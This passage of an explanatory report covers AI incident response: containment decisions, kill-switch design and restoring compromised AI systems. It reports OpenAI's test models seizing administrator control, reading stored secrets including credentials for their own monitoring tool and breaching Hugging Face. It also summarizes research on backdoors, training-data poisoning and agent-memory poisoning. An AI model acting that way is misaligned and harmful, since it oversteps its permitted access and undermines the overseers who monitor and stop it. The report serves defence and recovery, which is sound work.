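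It is also unclear how much harm the refusals did. Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost to them. It retrieved some of the logs while it was already working to stop the intrusion, so the refusals may have delayed the investigation more than they delayed stopping the intruder. There is better evidence that the attack lasted longer because the alert paged nobody.

Providers can reduce the problem by vetting defenders and giving them less restricted models. After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for this, Trusted Access for Cyber. Vetting in advance seems the best answer for most companies, because it keeps the safeguards in place for everyone else. But a victim still depends on the provider's decision, and Rob Lee, who wrote the SANS Institute post, argues that an exception process cannot replace a model the company has already tested on its own machines. A local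 model keeps attack data and stolen credentials inside the company, which Hugging Face counted as a second benefit.

The retailer probably doesn't have the hardware or staff to run such a model. Before any breach, it could instead ask the firm it would call for help whether that firm has vetted access or a local model.

### When to stop a service

During even a fast investigation, somebody has to decide whether to keep the service running. OpenAI faced that decision several times on its own systems.

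On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to a test of OpenAI's models, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that models had gained administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline, made changes and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

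Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the decision of 27 June as a missed warning, and OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. With hindsight, stopping the test would clearly have been the better choice, especially since no customers depended on it. But stopping it might only have delayed the trouble, because when OpenAI did shut down the affected system in July, it restarted the tests before it understood everything the models had been doing. Shutting down a system gives investigators time to work, but the company loses that benefit if it restarts too soon.

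Another alert followed at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, the models read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created an administrator account. An automatic cut-off at 12:10 could have prevented both.

Automatic cut-offs are attractive for that reason, but they can also close a healthy service. A simple rule for a single alarm is to stop if

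p × H > C

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, H is the harm that stopping would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of stopping. Suppose an intruder would cost the retailer $2,000 in the hour it takes to investigate. If closing the assistant for that hour costs $500, the retailer should close it when the alarm has more than a 25% chance of being real. If pausing refunds costs only $50 and would prevent the same harm, a 2.5% chance is enough.

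The chance that an alarm is real can be surprisingly low. Suppose the retailer has two intrusions a year, and its alarm catches 90% of them but goes off falsely in one hour out of 200. The second column of figures shows the case where the retailer waits until two such alarms go off in the same hour, assuming the alarms fail independently.

| | One alarm | Two alarms together |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per year | 44 | 0.2 |
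| Intrusions caught per year, out of two | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4% | 88% |

The retailer should pause refunds but leave the assistant running if one alarm goes off, and shut the assistant down if two go off together. This is why software like Hugging Face's checks for several weak signals at once. The 88% figure is optimistic because real alarms are rarely independent. For example, a holiday sale might increase refunds and logins enough to set off both alarms in the same hour.

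Attackers can also trigger a cut-off deliberately. If a competitor learns that a burst of strange refund requests shuts down the assistant, it can send one every Saturday and disrupt the retailer without breaking in. The retailer should therefore let outsiders' behaviour trigger only small, temporary measures, and require evidence from inside its systems before shutting down the whole assistant.

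Decoy credentials can provide good evidence of an intrusion. Red Sky Alliance reports that the Cloud Security Alliance recommends planting them widely, because current models have difficulty telling real credentials from fake ones. That advantage may not last as models improve. An intruder who recognised a decoy could use it to force a shutdown, but that would reveal the intrusion.

The cut-off must also be out of the intruder's reach. OpenAI's models obtained credentials for the tool meant to monitor them, and an intruder with that access might be able to silence an alarm or block a shutdown. The retailer could reduce this risk by running the program that shuts down the assistant under a separate account that the assistant's credentials cannot access. Constellation Research raises the more basic problem that a kill switch is of little use to a company that cannot see what its agents are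 doing.

Few companies have published measurements of how well their cut-offs work. OpenAI reports that the safeguards it uses on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. This is encouraging, but recognising an attack afterwards is easier than stopping one without also interrupting thousands of harmless tasks. Simulations such as *BlueSTAR* at least penalise both slow containment and needless disruption.

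The retailer could measure its response time and false alarm rate on its own systems. To measure response time, a member of staff could use a decoy key on a Saturday night without warning the on-call engineer, and record how long it takes for the page to arrive, the engineer to act and a test credential to stop working everywhere. To measure the false alarm rate, the retailer could run last year's ordinary records through the alarm and count how often it would have shut down the assistant unnecessarily.

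## Whether a compromised AI system can be restored to a trusted state

After an operator cuts off an intruder, the system may still contain changes the intruder made. Recovering ordinary software mostly means reinstalling it from a clean copy. An AI service also depends on weights, documents and saved notes, and an intruder can alter any of these without altering a program.

Operators can usually restore credentials and code. They can restore documents and notes if they kept old copies and recorded where each entry came from. But nobody can yet prove that a model's weights contain no hidden behaviour, so trust in a model depends largely on knowing how its developer made it and who could have tampered with it.

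| Part | Known-good state | How to check it | How to return to it | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Issued after the intruder lost access | Confirm that the old ones fail everywhere | Cancel and reissue | Whatever the intruder read with them |
| Code and instructions | Built from approved text with untouched tools | Compare checksums with the approved release | Rebuild on a clean machine | Effects of the altered version while it ran |
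| Weights | A version from before anyone could interfere with training | Checksum, signature and training records | Load the earlier version or retrain | Copies that other people already have |
| Training data | A saved collection with a known source for each item | Compare with the saved collection | Remove suspect items, then retrain | Influence on models already released |
| Document store | The approved text of each document | Compare with approvals stored elsewhere | Restore an old copy and re-enter later updates | Advice that customers have already followed |
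| Agent memory | Notes from known, trusted sources | Trace each note to its source | Delete suspect notes or restore an old copy | Useful notes made since that copy |
| Actions already taken | Every action matches a genuine request | Compare the agent's records with those of banks and other outside services | Cancel or compensate | Money spent and messages read |

### Credentials, code and instructions

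Credentials are the easiest part to restore, but the retailer has to clean a machine before issuing it a new key. Otherwise, an intruder who still controls the machine can take the new key too.

The retailer also has to find every credential the intruder could have read. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps. It stores the keys for its models in one file, its Telegram token in another and its WhatsApp credentials in a separate folder. If an owner replaced only the model keys, an intruder could still use the chat accounts.

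For code, a known-good state is a program built from approved source code with tools that nobody has tampered with. The retailer can compare the program's checksum with that of the approved release. An AI service also runs on plain-text instructions, which should likewise be compared with approved versions. OpenClaw's personality, safety limits and skills are in text files that its owner or an intruder can edit, and reinstalling the program would normally leave those edits in place. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw keeps old copies of its main settings file, which an investigator can compare to see what changed. Someone who controlled the computer could presumably edit those copies too, so the retailer should keep its own copies elsewhere.

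### What a checksum proves about weights

A developer can calculate a checksum of a model's weights and sign it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file is the one the developer signed. This protects very well against an intruder who swaps or edits the weights later, as long as the private key is safe.

Signing a model's weights does not protect against tampering that happened before the signing. If an attacker planted a hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor, during training, the developer would unknowingly sign the altered weights, and every later signature check would pass. A model with a backdoor acts normally until it meets a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and then does what the attacker trained it to do.

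Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much bad training data an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

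With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size tested, and the models produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally otherwise. With 100 it failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. This contradicts earlier researchers' assumption that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

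Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples mostly determined whether the attack worked, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

This is good evidence that a correctly signed model could be unsound, but weak evidence about how many are. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the leading models are probably far larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether behaviours planted at the start survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

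Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. If the trigger is three words in a particular order from a list of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible triggers, and a retailer that tests its system with 50 questions each morning will almost certainly miss the right one.

### Removing a hidden behaviour

An operator who suspects that a model has been compromised can train it further to try to remove any hidden behaviour, but early results were discouraging. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that some planted behaviours survived standard safety training. Training models on examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour could even teach them to recognise their triggers better.

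Later results are more mixed. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that further training on clean data almost erased crude backdoors in two small models, but not backdoors designed to last. Souly and colleagues found that a long run of clean training slowly weakened a planted behaviour. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) that a run of only 20 steps had no effect.

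Bouger and colleagues worked with six models that had up to eight planted behaviours each, such as switching to French or writing in capitals after a trigger. They trained each model to ignore one trigger and checked whether the others still worked. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the switch to German also suppressed the switch to French. But two behaviours that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the other kinds.

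This suggests that a defender who doesn't know the trigger could plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, hoping to remove the attacker's backdoor as well. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this in 115 experiments on one 8-billion-parameter model that could use tools. Their planted behaviours included transferring money when the user's location was Reykjavik.

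Planting the defender's backdoor erased the original backdoor in about 56% of the experiments. In the rest, the original still worked to some extent, or its trigger set off the defender's behaviour instead. Removing the defender's backdoor then eliminated almost all the original backdoors that remained. Huang and colleagues scored 40 runs after this step, and in 35 of them the original behaviour appeared less than 5% of the time.

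An attacker can make repair harder by planting several backdoors at once. In models with two to four backdoors, the first step removed only 36% of them, though the second again removed most of the rest. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the trigger in a repaired model that behaved normally. It is unclear whether such traces would make the backdoor easier to revive.

The researchers could measure their success only because they knew the triggers. An operator with a suspect model would not know them, so after following the same steps, the operator could not tell whether the result was like the 35 successes or the five failures. The operator would be relying on average results from one small model, against an attacker who may have read the same research.

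Returning to an earlier version is therefore safer than repair, if the developer has one from before anyone could have interfered. This requires the training records that NIST's draft guidance recommends. The retailer, which rents its model, can ask its provider whether it could return to an older version and how quickly.

### Training data

A developer can keep a checksummed copy of its training data and a record of where each item came from. If an intruder later alters the working copy, comparing it with the saved copy will reveal the changes. As with weights, this comparison will not detect data that was already poisoned when the developer saved the copy.

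Reading a sample of the training data won't help much in finding poisoned documents. The largest models in the experiment by Souly and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens (the pieces of words that models process), and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean documents were about as long, there were roughly 155 million documents. Somebody who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing one of the 250 poisoned documents. Knowing where each document came from is more useful, because a developer who learns that a website was compromised can remove everything from that site.

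Cleaning the data also does not change a model already trained on it. The developer has to retrain the model on the cleaned data, either from scratch or from a version saved before it was trained on the bad items. Retraining could be quick for the retailer's small fraud-screening model but extremely expensive for a leading language model.

### A second fall in performance

In systems that keep learning while in use, fixing the original fault can cause new problems. In the doctoral dissertation *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rimawi (2025) studied an industrial robot that learns to classify objects from human demonstrations. The robot acts alone when its model is confident enough. Otherwise, a person does the task and the model learns from it.

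The dissertation measures performance as the share of recent actions that the robot took without human help:

autonomy = actions taken alone ÷ all actions in a recent window

Suppose the window is the last five actions. A well-trained robot in good light takes all five without human help and scores 1. Then the lights fail, the model has low confidence in classifying every dark image, and the score drops to 0. People intervene, the model learns to classify objects in the dark, and the score returns to 1. When somebody repairs the lights, the score falls again because the model has partly forgotten what objects look like in good light. Rimawi attributes this second fall to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a model learns something new.

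Rimawi ran four experiments with the real robot and more than 800 in simulation for each type of recovery policy. The simulated disruptions were darkness and an attack that applied a filter to the images. Neither involved an attacker who watched the defence and changed tactics, so the experiments don't show how large a second fall would be after a deliberate attack.

A bigger limitation for security is that the measure, like an uptime score, does not reflect whether the work is correct, so a robot that confidently put every object in the wrong box would score 1.

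The mechanism probably carries over to any system that learns during an attack. Suppose the retailer retrains its fraud model every night on the latest refunds, and an intruder spends a month making false ones. Removing the intruder would not undo that training, and the model might keep approving similar refunds or start flagging ordinary ones. The retailer should stop the nightly training as soon as it suspects an intrusion, then restore a version of the model from before the intrusion began. The rented assistant is less exposed, because its weights don't change when customers talk to it.

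### Choosing a copy of the document store

A retailer learns on 30 November that its AI assistant has been telling customers who request a refund for a laptop to keep the laptop. Somebody has changed one sentence in the returns policy. The retailer has nightly copies of its document store for the past 90 days, and the false sentence first appears in the copy from 9 November.

The copy from 8 November, now 22 days old, is the newest without that sentence. But the retailer doesn't know when the intruder first got in, and there may be earlier changes that nobody has noticed. An older copy is more likely to be clean but lacks more genuine updates.

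Suppose staff make 12 genuine updates a day, each costing $15 to find, check and re-enter. Restoring a copy with another false policy in it would cost $20,000. The chances in the table are the investigators' guesses.

| Age of copy | Updates lost | Cost of re-entering them | Chance of an earlier alteration | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 days | 264 | $3,960 | 40% | $8,000 | $11,960 |
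| 45 days | 540 | $8,100 | 10% | $2,000 | $10,100 |
| 90 days | 1,080 | $16,200 | 2% | $400 | $16,600 |

The 45-day copy is the best choice here. If a second false policy would cost only $5,000, the 22-day copy would be best.

The retailer can improve all three options by recording who approved each update and storing the approved text somewhere the intruder could not reach. A program could then re-enter every update that has a matching approval. If one update in ten has none, staff would check only 108 updates for the 90-day copy. That copy would then be the cheapest as well as the safest, with a total cost of about $2,000, compared with $2,800 for the 45-day copy and $8,400 for the 22-day one.

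A small experiment supports using the source of data to decide what to delete. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways to clean up an AI agent's memory, which works much like a document store, after 30 bad entries were planted in it. Each method was scored on removing the bad entries, keeping the good ones and preventing the bad ones from coming back. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored best, at 0.64 out of 1. Scanning the contents for signs of an attack scored only 0.036, because the scanners looked for suspicious instructions and leaked secrets, while the planted entries were plausible falsehoods.

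No automatic method could deal with a bad instruction inside a genuine entry from a trusted source without also destroying the genuine information. The retailer's altered policy is a similar case because only one sentence is wrong, so a person has to read it. The exact scores matter less than the large gap between them, because the same developer built the software and the test, and 30 entries is a small sample.

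The retailer could then disconnect the document store and have staff answer questions from a separate copy of the policies. It would save the altered store for investigators, restore the 90-day copy and re-enter approved updates, starting with safety notices. It would also rebuild the search index and delete any saved summaries of the old documents. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that contamination can return from indexes, summaries and copies after a clean-up that seemed complete. Before reconnecting the store, staff would test the assistant on every policy that changed.

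It is harder to correct what customers have already been told. At 1,200 questions a day, the assistant gave about 25,200 answers in the 21 days before the discovery. If its records show which documents it used for each answer, staff can find the answers based on the laptop policy, perhaps 1% of the total, or 252. Without those records, they would have to search all 25,200. If investigators find another false policy from 45 days ago, a retailer that deletes conversations after 30 days will be unable to trace some of the customers who were misled. Deleting conversations is still sensible, but the retailer could keep a short record of which document and version each answer used, without the customer's words.

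### Agent memory

Many AI agents save notes in one session for use in later ones. A planted note can therefore affect an agent's behaviour weeks after the attacker has gone.

The source of a note in an agent's memory is easy to lose. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious web page and saves a summary in its own words. The summary looks like the agent's own harmless note. When a user later asks about backups, the agent recalls the note and sends the user's data to the attacker. To delete notes by source, an operator therefore needs the system to record that the summary came from the web page.

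If an operator can identify the bad note, deleting it usually works. In tests at three difficulty levels reported in *MemPoison* (2026), more than 90% of previously poisoned answers became clean after the researchers deleted the bad note.

Finding the right memory entry without damaging others is harder. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted false memories in 310 cases across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. They gave each agent a general request to clean up its memory, without saying what was wrong. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the false memory in 86.3% of the cases where it had taken hold, but they did this and kept every required good memory in only 56.1%. An operator who checked only that the false memory was gone would greatly overestimate how well the repair had worked.

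Success rates also varied widely around the average, from 21% for the worst combination to 93% for the best. No memory system was safest with every agent and model. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per combination, so small differences between combinations may be due to chance. The retailer would learn more by testing its own set-up.

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for use after an agent has done something harmful. The method reruns the same request without each of the notes the agent used, one at a time, and treats a note as suspect if removing it prevents the harm. It also looks for notes that contradict others on the same subject. It then combines the scores from both checks and deletes the highest-ranked notes.

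In one test, Tan and colleagues used a shopping agent whose poisoned notes steered it towards a particular brand whenever someone wanted a toothbrush. With 15% of its notes poisoned, an agent running on GPT-4o bought the attacker's product in 83% of attempts. It never did so after the clean-up, while deleting the same number of notes at random made no improvement. But with 24% of the notes poisoned, the attack still succeeded 87% of the time after the clean-up. At that level, removing one bad note left others that supported the same behaviour, and the bad notes agreed with each other. In such cases, they suggest restoring the whole memory from an earlier copy.

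That brings back the problem of choosing a date, and the agent loses everything useful it has saved since. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) instead proposes making an agent ignore suspect memories, and reports that a group of cooperating agents completed 93% of their tasks despite planted information. Ignoring suspect memories may be a reasonable temporary measure, but the operator would still have to trust the mechanism that decides what to ignore.

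### Actions already taken

Restoring an agent does not undo what it did while it was compromised, so the operator also needs a list of the agent's actions. Gruber and Hilgert investigated how complete such a list could be for the AI assistant OpenClaw. They installed it on a virtual computer, copied the disk before and after each action, and compared the copies to find the traces the action left.

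The best evidence was the conversation transcript. It pairs each tool call, such as a command to delete a file, with its result, and often includes the user's request and some of the model's reasoning, so an investigator can trace many actions back to the message that led to them. When a user deletes a conversation, OpenClaw renames the transcript instead of erasing it. If a tool call appears in the software's logs but not in the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript.

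The gaps are serious, though:

- OpenClaw does not save the exact text that the model saw when it made a decision.
- Some model providers return only summaries of the model's reasoning, and these may leave out what actually influenced it.
- The transcript does not record changes that someone makes to the memory files from outside the agent.
- The software deletes logs more than 24 hours old when it starts up. An investigator who arrives two days later may have nothing to compare with the transcript.

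An investigator might therefore be able to prove that an agent sent a payment but not which document caused it to. Running the request again may not identify the document. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated a request for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a text file. This inconsistency also complicates Tan and colleagues' method, which depends on repeating requests, although averaging several runs should help.

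Gruber and Hilgert studied only the disk of one version of one assistant. The retailer's assistant might keep better records, especially if the retailer designs them before an incident. The retailer would want to save the documents behind each answer, the text given to the model and each tool call, all in storage that the assistant cannot edit.

Once the retailer has a list of the agent's actions, it should first cancel any that haven't happened yet. A compromised agent may have set up scheduled tasks that keep running after its memory is cleaned. In OpenClaw, an investigator can find these in a separate file. The retailer can then stop pending refunds and compare completed ones with the payment processor's records. It can also correct wrong advice and compensate customers who relied on it. But it can't recall an email that someone has read, and it may never recover money that an intruder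 has already spent.
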